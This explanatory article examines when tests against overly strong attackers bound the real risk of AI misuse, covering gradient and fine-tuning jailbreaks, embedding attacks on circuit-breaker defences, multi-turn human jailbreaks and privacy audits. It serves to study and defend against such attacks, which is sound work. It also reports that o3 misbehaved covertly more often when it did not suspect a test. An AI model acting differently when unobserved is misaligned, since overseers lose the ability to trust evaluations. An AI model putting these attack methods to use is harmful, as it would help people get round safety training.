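# When unrealistically strong attackers give useful safety bounds

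## What is an unrealistically strong attacker, and why test against one?

Companies that build AI models, and the outside groups that check their work, attack those models to find out how easily someone could misuse them. They often give the test attacker advantages that no real adversary would have, such as a view of the model's internal numbers or a guarantee against account bans. An attacker with such advantages is unrealistically strong. Testers hope its success rate will serve as a ceiling, because if even this attacker fails, real ones should fail too, though this doesn't always hold.

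A company might sell access to a chat model through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text and get text back but reveals nothing else about the model. The company's own testers run the same model on its servers, where they can also compute gradients, numbers that show which changes to a prompt would make a forbidden answer more likely. They use the gradients to search for a prompt that gets the model to explain, say, how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Any customer could type the resulting prompt, but none could have run the search that found it. A failed search is therefore encouraging evidence that customers would fail too, but it is much less clear what the company learns about customers when the search succeeds.

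### Inside the model

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text about the size of a short word. It converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that is often thousands long, and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate results, called activations, differ from prompt to prompt. The layers multiply by numbers called weights, often billions of them, which are learned in training and stay the same whatever the user types. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process.

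Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. An attack's success rate is the percentage of harmful requests that it gets the model to comply with.

A gradient measures sensitivity. It gives, for each number in a calculation, how much the output would shift if that number rose slightly. Developers use gradients to adjust weights during training, and attackers can use the same calculation to adjust the input. The idea is easiest to see with images. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, describe the best-known recipe, projected gradient descent, which repeats one step many times:

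new x = clip( x + α · sign(∇L) )

Here x is the image's pixel values, L measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to the pixels. Each step moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that increases L, and "clip" keeps the image close enough to the original that a person wouldn't notice the difference.

An attacker can't make small, continuous changes to text, because tokens are discrete. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways around this problem. An attacker can use gradients to choose which tokens to swap, or work out an ideal embedding and then look for real tokens near it. An attacker with enough access can also change the embeddings or activations directly, to values that no prompt may be able to produce.

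The attacker can also change the weights, for example by fine-tuning, which means continuing the model's training on a small set of new examples. A few harmful examples can be enough to undo the model's refusals. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses "tampering" for any attack on activations or weights. Its fine-tuning attacks used 128 examples or fewer.

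Security researchers say that a customer who can only send inputs and see outputs has "black-box access", while someone who can see and change everything inside the model has "white-box access". Grey-box access is in between and might include seeing the probabilities the model assigns to each token.

### What testers hand out

Developers can help a test attacker in ways other than giving it access to internals. In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, began attacking the safeguards that OpenAI had built against biological misuse of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. According to *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of the safeguards, the internal policy on what counted as misuse, and "helpful-only" versions of the models with certain guardrails removed. OpenAI also let the institute read the reasoning of the monitor models that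 watch conversations for signs of misuse, and switched off its system for banning accounts. OpenAI adds that real attackers would not have these non-public tools and information, and could have their accounts banned.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which government testers received the design of the safeguards and real-time scores from its classifiers, which rate how harmful an exchange looks. Neither company lists gradients or weights among what it shared. These testers knew far more than a criminal would and had far less reason to fear being caught, but they still attacked mostly by writing prompts.

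An affordance is anything an attacker may know, access, spend or get away with. A threat model states who the attacker is, what they want and which affordances they have. The test attacker is the attacker that an evaluation simulates, and the real attackers are the people who might attack the deployed system.

| Kind of affordance | What the test attacker may get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Gradients, embeddings, activations, weights | Che and colleagues retrain a model's weights to bring back knowledge that earlier training had suppressed |
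| Knowledge | How the defence works, what its filters report | Anthropic shows government testers its classifier scores |
| Budget | Queries, computing power, working hours, expert data | OpenAI's safeguards go through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns |
| Immunity | No bans, no detection, no police | OpenAI turns off account bans for UK AISI |
| Favourable targets | A foothold already granted, no defenders | An AI agent in a hacking test starts out logged in to a network that nobody is watching |

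### Why give an attacker so much?

Evaluators test against unrealistically strong attackers largely because they have less time than real attackers do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators still get days rather than weeks with a new model. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Real attackers have as long as the model stays on sale, and there are many more of them.

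Testers also cannot try every prompt. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens accepts 10^100 different 20-token prompts, which Che and colleagues note is vastly more than the number of particles in the known universe. Extra affordances make up for some of the time testers lack. Anthropic found that documentation let testers target promising weaknesses instead of searching blindly, and in experiments by Che and colleagues, tampering took less computation than the leading automated prompt searches. A week with gradients may reveal as much as two years without them, or far more, or less, and there is no agreed way to convert between the two.

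Testers also have to worry about attacks that nobody has invented yet. A test can only use jailbreaks that are already known, so the worst behaviour it finds is a lower bound on how badly the model can behave. Tampering with the model's weights is useful because it doesn't require guessing the wording of future jailbreaks. If a dangerous ability is still in the model, tampering may expose it long before anyone finds a prompt that does.

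Another reason to test against such an attacker is that secrecy may not protect a system. Cryptographers have assumed since the 1880s that the enemy knows how the system works and lacks only the key, because designs leak, employees leave, and patient outsiders work things out. AI developers have similar reasons for caution. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from people with no access to either model's internals. The attackers ran a gradient search on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and sent the resulting prompts to the closed models. Withholding GPT-4's gradients made the attack less direct but didn't prevent it.

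Che and colleagues add an analogy from engineering. Builders design a structure to carry several times its expected load because materials vary and people misjudge loads. More generally, safety-critical systems should face stresses in testing at least as extreme as those in use. The European Union has also brought this principle into regulation, telling developers in its code of practice for general-purpose AI to include safety margins when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

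The load-testing analogy gives a good reason to test against unrealistically strong attackers, but it is weaker as proof that the results apply to realistic ones. Loads vary on a single scale, so a beam that holds three tonnes will hold one. Attackers also differ in the methods they use, so a model might resist someone who edits its activations and still give way to a cleverly worded prompt. Resistance to a stronger attacker implies resistance to a weaker one only under certain conditions, and calling an attacker "stronger" doesn't guarantee that they hold.

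### The argument over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues draw on some of these considerations to argue that auditors should receive white-box access, which they conclude is more useful for finding problems even in a system that its owner will only ever deploy as a black box. In a black-box audit, an outsider can only send queries and read the replies. Such an audit can find failures but can't rule out others without further assumptions, because any finite number of queries leaves nearly every input untried. White-box access helps auditors find kinds of failure that a human tester would almost never stumble on, such as strings of apparent gibberish that work as jailbreaks. It also lets them fine-tune the model, which can bring out abilities that safety training has merely suppressed.

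The argument that white-box testers miss fewer failures is convincing. It gives weaker grounds for concluding that a model has no failures, because a gradient search is finite too. Casper and colleagues hope to get stronger assurance partly from attacks in the model's internal space and partly from understanding its computations, though they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to understand a large model's computations thoroughly.

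*Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024), by an auditor of commercial algorithms, rejected most of this within weeks. It argues that auditors needn't invent strange inputs, because they can use all the historical data on how a system treated actual people. It says their job is to decide whether something is going wrong, while engineers find out why. This seems right for a program that allocates medical care, but it applies poorly to deliberate misuse. An unreleased model has no record of how it treated people, and the person who matters most may be one user in several million who takes care to look like the others.

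A stronger objection is that a tester who retrains the weights learns about an altered copy, and needs a further argument to apply the findings to the product. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs, stresses that black-box results, by contrast, reflect how the system would behave in practice.

Testers can no longer safely assume even that faithfulness. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, write that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes a joint project with OpenAI on the model o3. When researchers deleted passages in which o3 reasoned that it was under evaluation, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted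 such passages. An ordinary customer cannot edit a model's reasoning this way. The researchers needed this access to see how the model might behave when it didn't suspect a test, not to imitate a powerful criminal.

Policy has moved some way towards the position of Casper and colleagues. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the European code, adequate access for outside evaluators can include activations, gradients and the model versions with the fewest safety measures. But outsiders' access to model internals remains highly limited, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). For now, usually only the developer can run the strongest tests on a closed model.

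### Unrealistic for which system?

None of the affordances in the table is unrealistic in itself. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, defines a closed model as one that people can reach only through controlled interfaces, and an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone may download, run and fine-tune. A customer of a closed model cannot realistically change its weights, but it is ordinary for a user of an open-weight model to do so at home. That user also has immunity, since the developer has no account to ban and no conversation to monitor.

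Some systems fall between open and closed models. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through its API, which let them change the model's weights without seeing them. Che and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to jailbreak the model. Thieves might also steal a closed model's weights, and anyone with a copy could then use it like an open model.

So a test attacker can easily be too weak. Che and colleagues observe that the safety tests Meta reported running before it released the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering, although anyone who downloaded the models could tamper with them.

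Eykholt and colleagues are more concerned about the opposite error. They cite a published attack on software that flags suspicious access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who is assumed to have white-box access to the detection software, and who makes a series of innocent-looking requests to hide the one that matters. When the attacker had the hospital's full access log, all of the covering requests got past the detector. With only part of the log, 25% did. Even partial access is a strong assumption, because 30% of a week's log is about 24,700 entries, and a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140. Someone in the IT department might have the access the attack requires, but that person could bypass the detector altogether.

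### To bound or to predict

A tester can bound risk by running a strong attack and arguing that real attackers will do no better. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) reason this way about a lone novice with less than $30,000. They want the test attackers to have at least the novice's affordances, so that the time the test attackers need is a cautious estimate of the time a novice would need.

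A tester can also use the same result to predict risk, claiming only that models that are easier to break with the strong attack are also easier to break with real ones. That claim is enough to rank ten models or to notice that a new version has got worse.

An attack can give a valid upper bound on what customers can achieve but be useless for comparing models, or the reverse. Suppose fine-tuning draws harmful answers from all ten models every time. The 100% success rate is a valid upper bound, but it doesn't help in choosing between the models. Now suppose the success rate of an attack on embeddings is ten percentage points below that of real jailbreaks on every model. It would rank the models correctly, but using it as an upper bound would be wrong for all ten.

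## When does resisting a stronger attacker prove resistance to a weaker one?

The claim that a strong attacker's result sets a ceiling for weaker attackers depends on a small piece of reasoning about sets. Let A be the set of attacks open to real attackers, and B the set open to the test attacker. An attack here means a whole course of action, such as sending a particular prompt, or retraining the weights on particular examples and then asking a question. Let R(x) be the harm that attack x does, which for now can simply be its success rate. If every attack in A is also in B, then

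max R over A ≤ max R over B

because the most harmful attack in A is itself one of the attacks in B. If the best possible attack in B succeeds 5% of the time, nothing in A can do better than 5%.

Testers usually can't measure the maximum of R over B, because B is far too large to search exhaustively. They report R(x̂), where x̂ is the most harmful attack they found. Neither R(x̂) nor the real attackers' best result can exceed the maximum over B, but the inequality doesn't show which of the two is higher.

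To see when the tester's figure is high enough, write M_A and M_B for the two maxima and s for the search shortfall, the gap between the best attack that the test attacker's affordances allow and the best one the test found. Then R(x̂) = M_B − s, and so

R(x̂) ≥ M_A exactly when s ≤ M_B − M_A

The tester's figure is a safety bound, meaning that real attackers won't exceed it, as long as the extra affordances raised the figure by more than missed attacks lowered it.

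Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) made the same distinction for image classifiers in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They define a classifier's true adversarial risk as its average error when every image undergoes the worst change the rules permit. Any actual attack program underestimates this risk or, at best, measures it exactly. They call the difference between the true risk and the program's estimate the model's "obscurity" to that program. A model with high obscurity has many weaknesses that the program misses.

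Suppose customers attacking a chat model can at best get it to comply with 12% of harmful requests, while an ideal test attacker with access to the weights could reach 90%. The access then adds 78 percentage points. If the company's test finds an attack that works 60% of the time, it falls 30 points short of the ideal attacker. That is less than 78, so 60% is a valid upper bound on what customers can do, though it is five times too high. If a less skilled team runs the test and reaches only 8%, it falls 82 points short, and the company reports an upper bound of 8% when customers can reach 12%.

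The company sees only the 60 or the 8, never the 12 or the 90, so it can't tell from the results which situation it is in. The problem is worse because the invalid result looks better than the valid one.

### What a usable bound needs

A test against a stronger attacker must meet four conditions to give a usable bound on the harm a weaker one could do. The stronger attacker must be able to do everything the weaker one can. The worst attack found in the test must be close enough to the worst one available to the stronger attacker. The measure of harm must mean the same thing in the test as in the world. Finally, the bound must be tight enough to inform a decision.

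Containment means that the test attacker can do everything a real attacker can do. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, include this condition when they define an audit as simulating an adversary with at least the power and information one would presume a realistic adversary to have. Containment fails if, for example, testers can edit the model's activations but send only one message per conversation, while customers can chat for an hour. It can also fail after the test. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Cases* that users keep inventing better "scaffolding", the software and prompting techniques built around a model. Real attackers can therefore do more the longer the model is on sale, but the test covered only what was possible when it ran.

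The test attacker doesn't need to know every secret, however. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) sets two requirements for a secret that the defender may keep, such as a cryptographic key. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. Fresh random noise in every calculation meets both requirements, but a single fixed set of numbers added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can find those numbers by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. If the test attacker lacks a secret that real attackers could extract, its abilities don't include all of theirs, so resisting it doesn't prove resistance to them.

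Containment concerns what the test attacker is allowed to do, whether or not they do it. A team that may write prompts but spends its whole week on gradient attacks still satisfies containment, and the prompts it never tried count toward the search shortfall.

The shortfall is hard to estimate because nobody knows M_B. A few hundred random samples are usually enough to estimate an average, but they can easily miss a maximum. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the search would have found a weakness if there were one, which is a more tractable question. Sometimes the design of the search shows that it might not have. For example, a tester who finds attacks on one model and tries them on another may fail however long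 they continue, because the two models can have different weaknesses. One image defence appeared to keep 75% accuracy under attack, but a better search reduced its accuracy to zero.

Clymer and colleagues face the same difficulty in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One version holds that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if its developer removed every restriction. This version requires a team of testers who are "sufficiently competitive" with malicious users at thinking up harmful strategies, and fine-tuning that reliably brings out whatever the model can do. They say researchers don't yet understand well when fine-tuning does this reliably, and they want developers to leave a margin of safety to cover what the testers miss.

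Even when the search for attacks is perfect, the measure of harm can be wrong. Testers can't ask a model to help build an actual biological weapon, so they use proxy tasks, such as scoring above 50% on a set of related questions. A proxy gives an upper bound only if any model that fails it would also be unable to do the real thing. If the grader scores each reply separately, it records zero harm when an attacker splits a forbidden project into twenty innocent-looking questions. Averages can also mislead, because a success rate of 15% over 200 harmful requests could mean certain success on thirty of them, and an attacker may care about only one.

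A valid bound also has to be tight enough to settle the decision. If the company in the example will release its model only when customers' success rate is below 20%, a bound of 15% is tight enough, but a bound of 60% is not, because the true rate could still be above or below 20%.

Each affordance the tester adds makes containment more secure but raises M_B, which loosens the ideal bound. The gap between M_B and M_A also leaves room for imperfect search, because the reported figure can fall short of M_B by up to that gap without dropping below M_A. If the test attacker exactly matches the real ones, M_A equals M_B, and any shortfall makes the reported figure too low. People who complain that test attackers are unrealistic tend to overlook this reason to prefer them. This advantage exists only if the extra affordances help the tester find more harmful attacks.

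### Failed attacks and successful ones

If a strong attacker searches well and still rarely succeeds, that is evidence that any attacker with only a subset of its options would rarely succeed either. But a 60% success rate shows only that M_B, the strong attacker's best possible success rate, is at least 60%. The best possible rate for real attackers could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

A weak attacker's success, by contrast, shows that any attacker with at least the same options could succeed too. Carlini and colleagues apply this to the test researchers favour for image classifiers, which lets the attacker change each pixel only slightly. They warn that a classifier that resists such an attacker may not resist realistic ones, who needn't keep their changes small. But they think a classifier that fails this test will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers.

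A strong attacker's success is better evidence about weaker attackers when it produces something they could use, such as a working prompt found by gradient search, whereas retraining the weights may produce nothing usable by them.

How much a failed attack proves depends on how likely it was to succeed against a vulnerable model. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has a serious weakness. If a search that would find such a weakness nine times in ten finds nothing, the probability falls to about 9%. If the search would find it only two times in ten, the probability falls only to about 44%. Giving the attacker more affordances is worthwhile mainly because it can make the test more likely to find a weakness that exists.

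### Proofs that cover every attack

Researchers can sometimes prove something about all the attacks in B at once instead of testing them one at a time. For classifiers, such a proof is called certified robustness. In the approach that Uesato and colleagues describe, researchers replace the intractable problem of finding the worst attack with a relaxation, an easier problem that a computer can solve exactly. The relaxation allows every move the original problem allowed and some impossible ones, so its maximum is at least as high. This is the containment argument again, with an imaginary attacker whose best move can be calculated, so there is no search shortfall.

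Another method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Two similar images produce largely overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so a small change to the image can't shift the vote very far. If a share p of the noisy copies, more than half, gets the winning answer, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then no change smaller than

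σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the limit is 0.64, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. The guarantee holds against attackers with gradients, unlimited computing power and methods nobody has thought of yet.

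The guarantee does not cover larger changes. Turning one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1 is a change of size 1, which is already outside the guarantee. Most rotations of the image and most stickers on a road sign are also outside it. The proof guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so if the classifier is wrong about the original image, the proof can guarantee the same wrong answer for all nearby images. In practice the software estimates p by sampling, which adds a small chance of error.

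Guarantees are harder to prove for text than for images. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that one can't add Gaussian noise to words as one can to pixels, and that the fixed template around a user's message has to stay intact. The best-known attempt at a guarantee, SmoothLLM, alters random characters in several copies of a prompt, runs them and combines the responses. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least k characters have changed. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this assumption rarely holds. In its experiments with gradient-based attacks and attacks that rewrite prompts in ordinary language, success rates fell gradually as more characters changed. The paper instead assumes that a jailbreak fails with at least a certain probability once at least k characters have changed, and fits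 that probability to the observed attacks.

The revised certificate is more believable, but it covers only attacks that respond to altered characters the way the measured ones did, rather than every attack in a predefined set. A jailbreak that relies on the general drift of a long story might fall outside it, because it might still work after many typing errors. Newer work such as *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) extends the theory to smoothing defences in general, but for any guarantee of this type, we still need to know which attacks satisfy the assumption.

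### Differential privacy: a bound with a theorem behind it

Privacy researchers have a better-developed theorem about a very strong attacker, and they have spent years measuring how loose its bound is. They worry that a model trained on, say, hospital records may reveal something about the patients. In the basic attack, called membership inference, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

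*Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard as a game. The adversary chooses two datasets, D and D′, which are identical except that D′ contains one extra record. The trainer secretly picks one and trains on it. The adversary, who knows every other record and has unlimited computing power, then guesses from the output which dataset was used.

A training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

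Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure, often one in 100,000. Now let S be all the outputs that would lead the adversary to guess that the record was there. The probability on the left becomes the true positive rate (TPR), the chance of saying "there" when it was. The one on the right becomes the false positive rate (FPR), the chance of saying "there" when it wasn't. So for any attack whatever,

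TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Suppose an attacker wrongly labels 1% of absent records as present. With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so, ignoring δ, the attacker can correctly identify at most 2.72% of the records that were present, which is real protection. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the same inequality limits the true positive rate to 2,981%, which rules nothing out. The swapped version of the definition lowers the limit only to 99.97%. An ε of 8 offers meaningful protection only against attackers who need to be extremely sure. If an attacker wrongly labels only 1 in 100,000 absent records as present, it can identify at most about 3% of the records that were present.

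A differential privacy guarantee still holds after any further processing of the output, so it covers an attacker who sees only something computed from what the strongest adversary sees, such as a model's answers instead of its weights. The guarantee also doesn't depend on finding the best attack, because the theorem covers every possible guessing rule. However, the bound may be higher than what the weaker attacker can actually achieve.

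Developers have a strong incentive to use large values of ε, because small values reduce accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The best classifier with ε near 1 was 60% accurate, and exceeding 80% required an ε of about 8. Classifiers trained without privacy protection exceed 99%. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) calls ε = 10 almost vacuous as a formal guarantee but says it may still give substantial protection in practice.

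How the proof works gives grounds for that hope. The usual private training method, DP-SGD, computes a gradient for each record, shrinks any that exceeds a fixed length, and adds random noise before updating the model. The proof adds up the leakage from every step, so it assumes the adversary sees every intermediate version of the model. It also assumes the adversary can write a gradient directly instead of submitting a record. Most companies release only the final model and compute their own gradients. Nasr and colleagues explain that the proof makes these assumptions because nobody knows how to prove a better bound for deep neural networks without them.

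### Taking the affordances away one at a time

An audit approaches ε from below. Rearranging the inequality gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

so anyone who carries out an attack many times and measures its error rates can calculate a value that the true ε must be at least as large as. The theorem supplies the upper limit. By running audits with different adversaries, researchers can see which of the proof's generous assumptions account for the distance between the two.

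Nasr and colleagues did this with six adversaries in 2021, training up to a thousand models for each experiment.

| Adversary | What the adversary can do | Leakage found |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Query the finished model about an ordinary record | ε of 0.31, against a proven limit of 4 (CIFAR-10) |
| Planted record | Add one record designed to stand out, then query the finished model | Higher than the customer's |
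| Planted record, all versions | Also see every intermediate model | Slightly higher again; 0.25 against 2 on shopping records |
| Changing record | Replace the planted record at every step | 0.37 against 2 on shopping records |
| Planted gradient | Write a gradient directly | Consistently higher than with records |
| Rigged dataset | Also choose all the other data and the training settings | 3.6 against 4 |

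The difference between 0.31 and 4 is larger than it looks, because ε is an exponent. An ε of 0.31 corresponds to a true positive rate 1.4 times the false positive rate, while an ε of 4 allows a true positive rate 55 times the false positive rate.

Seeing the intermediate models helped the adversary surprisingly little unless it could also change the record in response to them. Direct control of gradients and of the rest of the data mattered more. The adversary that nearly reached the theoretical limit did so under absurd conditions, with the learning rate set to zero so that the model never learned anything. That result still showed that the proof can't be improved much without new assumptions about the attacker, and that the auditors' methods could find nearly all the leakage in at least one setting.

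Nasr and colleagues give two possible explanations for the customer's low figure. The theorem may greatly overstate what such attackers can do, or the attack may have been poor. In the terms used earlier, the gap between 0.31 and 4 contains both looseness and search shortfall, as well as statistical caution. The customer's attack had a true positive rate of 1.7% and a false positive rate of 0.2%, which give an ε of about 2.1 before allowing for chance. Most of the drop to 0.31 comes from allowing for chance in a thousand trials. With that many trials, even an attacker who guessed right every time could not have demonstrated an ε above 5.60.

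Later auditors found stronger attacks for adversaries with less access. By 2024, Annamalai and De Cristofaro had reported leakage close to the theoretical limit for an adversary who sees only the final model's responses, though their attack also relied on training that started from weights chosen to make it easy. Some of the apparent safety against realistic attackers now seemed to be due to auditors having used weak attacks.

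Many of these audits overstated their results, as Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*. A membership attack gives each record a score and guesses that the record was in the training data if the score is above some threshold. Auditors often tried many thresholds, kept whichever gave the highest ε, and calculated their confidence as if they had chosen that threshold in advance. In simulations with a known ε, lower bounds that should have exceeded it at most 5% of the time did so up to 19.4% of the time.

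Dorseuil and colleagues reran several well-known audits with valid statistics, and the lower bounds from the audits that contained this mistake fell by between 5% and 93%. In the 2024 audit, where the proven limit was 4, the lower bound fell from 3.47 to 2.74. In a 2023 audit where the adversary had white-box access, the demonstrated leakage at settings of 4 and above fell from 78% to 88% of the limit to 46% to 75%. The corrected methods are conservative, so the slack is probably not quite as large as these numbers suggest, but the evidence that the theorem is nearly tight is weaker than it was a year ago.

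Auditors are also still improving their searches. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) gets more evidence from a single training run by planting many records and tracking them throughout training. Mitchell and colleagues studied organisations that fine-tune a language model on private text and release only new text that the model generates. An adversary who has only the generated text is weaker than one who has the model. Earlier audits of this weaker adversary looked for generated examples that resembled the private ones, or counted pairs of neighbouring words. Mitchell and colleagues instead trained a second model on the released text and attacked that model. This detected much fainter traces of the private text, showing that earlier audits had underestimated the weaker adversary.

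Modi and colleagues report the most awkward result for anyone who would rather trust an audit than the theorem. They added a filter to DP-SGD that regularly discards the records with the most unusual gradients, and proved that it leaves the theoretical guarantee unchanged. The filter greatly reduced measured leakage against adversaries who could plant records but saw only the final model. In one audit on images of handwritten digits, measured leakage fell from 3.46 to 0, while the proven limit stayed at 10.

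They then let the adversary write gradients and know the filter's settings. This adversary planted two groups of gradients that cancelled each other out, arranged so that the filter would remove only one group and leave the other exposed. The filter, which had nearly eliminated leakage to the weaker adversary, raised measured leakage to this one from 4.43 to 27.26. These figures are for hundreds of planted gradients together, so they don't contradict the limit of 10 for a single record.

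Modi and colleagues failed to reproduce this attack with ordinary records because they couldn't control the size of the resulting gradients well enough. A company that computes its own gradients and keeps its intermediate models private may therefore be much safer than the theorem implies, or the attack may be possible with ordinary records by a method nobody has found yet. For now, the company can guarantee an ε of 10. It can report that auditors with realistic access found an ε close to 0, but it can't guarantee that value.

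## Why do defences that pass strong tests fall to weaker attackers?

Most defences for AI models have no mathematical proof that they work. Their designers attack them, report how often the best attack worked, and take a low figure as evidence of safety. When other researchers repeat the test with a better attack, the attack's success rate often rises from a few per cent to nearly 100%. Sometimes the attackers who succeed have far less access to the model than those who failed.

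### Gradients that lead nowhere

Researchers understand this problem best in image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed robustness against white-box attackers but offered no proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they made the gradient useless as a guide for attacks but left the classifier's weaknesses in place. The paper's new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, while following the rules each defence's designers had set for the attacker.

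One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.68 both become 1111110000. A small change to a pixel usually has no effect unless the value crosses a threshold such as 0.7, which flips another digit. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so an attacker can't use it to work out how to change the pixels. The designers knew this, so they built a special attack for the encoded images and trained the classifier to withstand it. Under that attack, the classifier kept 80% accuracy on small photographs when no pixel could change by more than about 3% of its range.

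The designers also tried a weaker attacker, who never looked inside the defended classifier. This attacker made misleading images for a different classifier and submitted them to the defended one, whose accuracy fell to 67%. A white-box attacker could have submitted the same images, so the best white-box attack must reduce accuracy to 67% or less. The designers' own results therefore showed that their white-box search had missed a stronger attack.

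Athalye and colleagues improved the search by computing the classifier's answer with the real encoding and the gradient with a smooth approximation of that encoding. This gradient pointed in roughly the right direction, and accuracy fell to 30%. A classifier with similar training but no encoding kept 47% accuracy, so the encoding had made the classifier less robust.

Other defences made the gradient unreliable or too small to use. One resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random choice was a poor guide to the next. The designers' best attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed a search over more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random choices and reduced accuracy to zero. Another defence, PixelDefend, cleaned up each image through such a long chain of calculations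 that the gradient shrank to almost nothing before it reached the pixels. Its claimed accuracy of 46% fell to 9%.

A white-box attack can do worse than an attack without gradients because it relies entirely on gradients to decide how to change the image. If the gradients are zero, random or far too large, the image either stays the same or changes without getting closer to fooling the model. Bad gradients don't affect an attacker who tries different images and keeps whatever works.

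### The circuit-breaker retest

A similar case soon arose with language models. Circuit breakers, a defence from 2024, train a model to disrupt its own internal activations when it starts to produce harmful text, which often turns the answer into gibberish. The designers reported that this worked even against attackers who could change the input embeddings without limit. Such attacks succeeded 15.7% of the time on a Mistral model and 9.6% on a Llama 3 model.

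Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made three simple changes to the attack and did no further tuning. The original search was very sensitive to step size, so they used a different rule for updating the embeddings. They also started from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of x's. Together, these two changes raised success to 57.2% on one model and 51.7% on the other, and required no extra computation. The third change was to sample 20 answers during each attack and count the attack as successful if any of them was harmful, which raised success to 100% on both models.

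Counting the best of 20 answers is fair, since an attacker can also read 20 answers and keep one, but it gives the automatic judge 20 chances to make a mistake. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 outputs by hand and found one that the judge had wrongly labelled harmful, though other answers to the same request were harmful.

Some researchers describe embedding attacks as unrealistically strong for testing proprietary models, whose customers can send only text, but still recommend them as a sanity check. In image classification, an attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed, so a success rate of 9.6% for an unlimited attack suggests a problem with the attack.

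This is a good reason to check the attack, but the result is much weaker evidence about the defence. The improved attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers, so its 100% success rate doesn't show whether circuit breakers help against people who type prompts. And if testers blamed every low success rate on a faulty search, no result could count in a defence's favour. Schwinn and Geisler concede that the rule from image classification may not apply to language models. A reasonable, limited use of the check would be to re-examine the attack whenever an embedding test gives a low success rate, before anyone publishes that rate as a safety bound.

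### One message against a conversation

Circuit breakers did turn out to be weak against ordinary prompts, but it took human-written prompts to show this. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports tests by experienced red teamers, people who attack models to find their faults. They had only a chat window and could not see the model's internals or output probabilities. Up to three of them worked separately on each of 240 harmful requests, each spending at most 30 minutes. Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks, two of which used the model's weights and gradients.

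| Defence | Best white-box attack | All six automated attacks together | Human red teamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 2.9% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT, which trains against attacks on activations | 2.9% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
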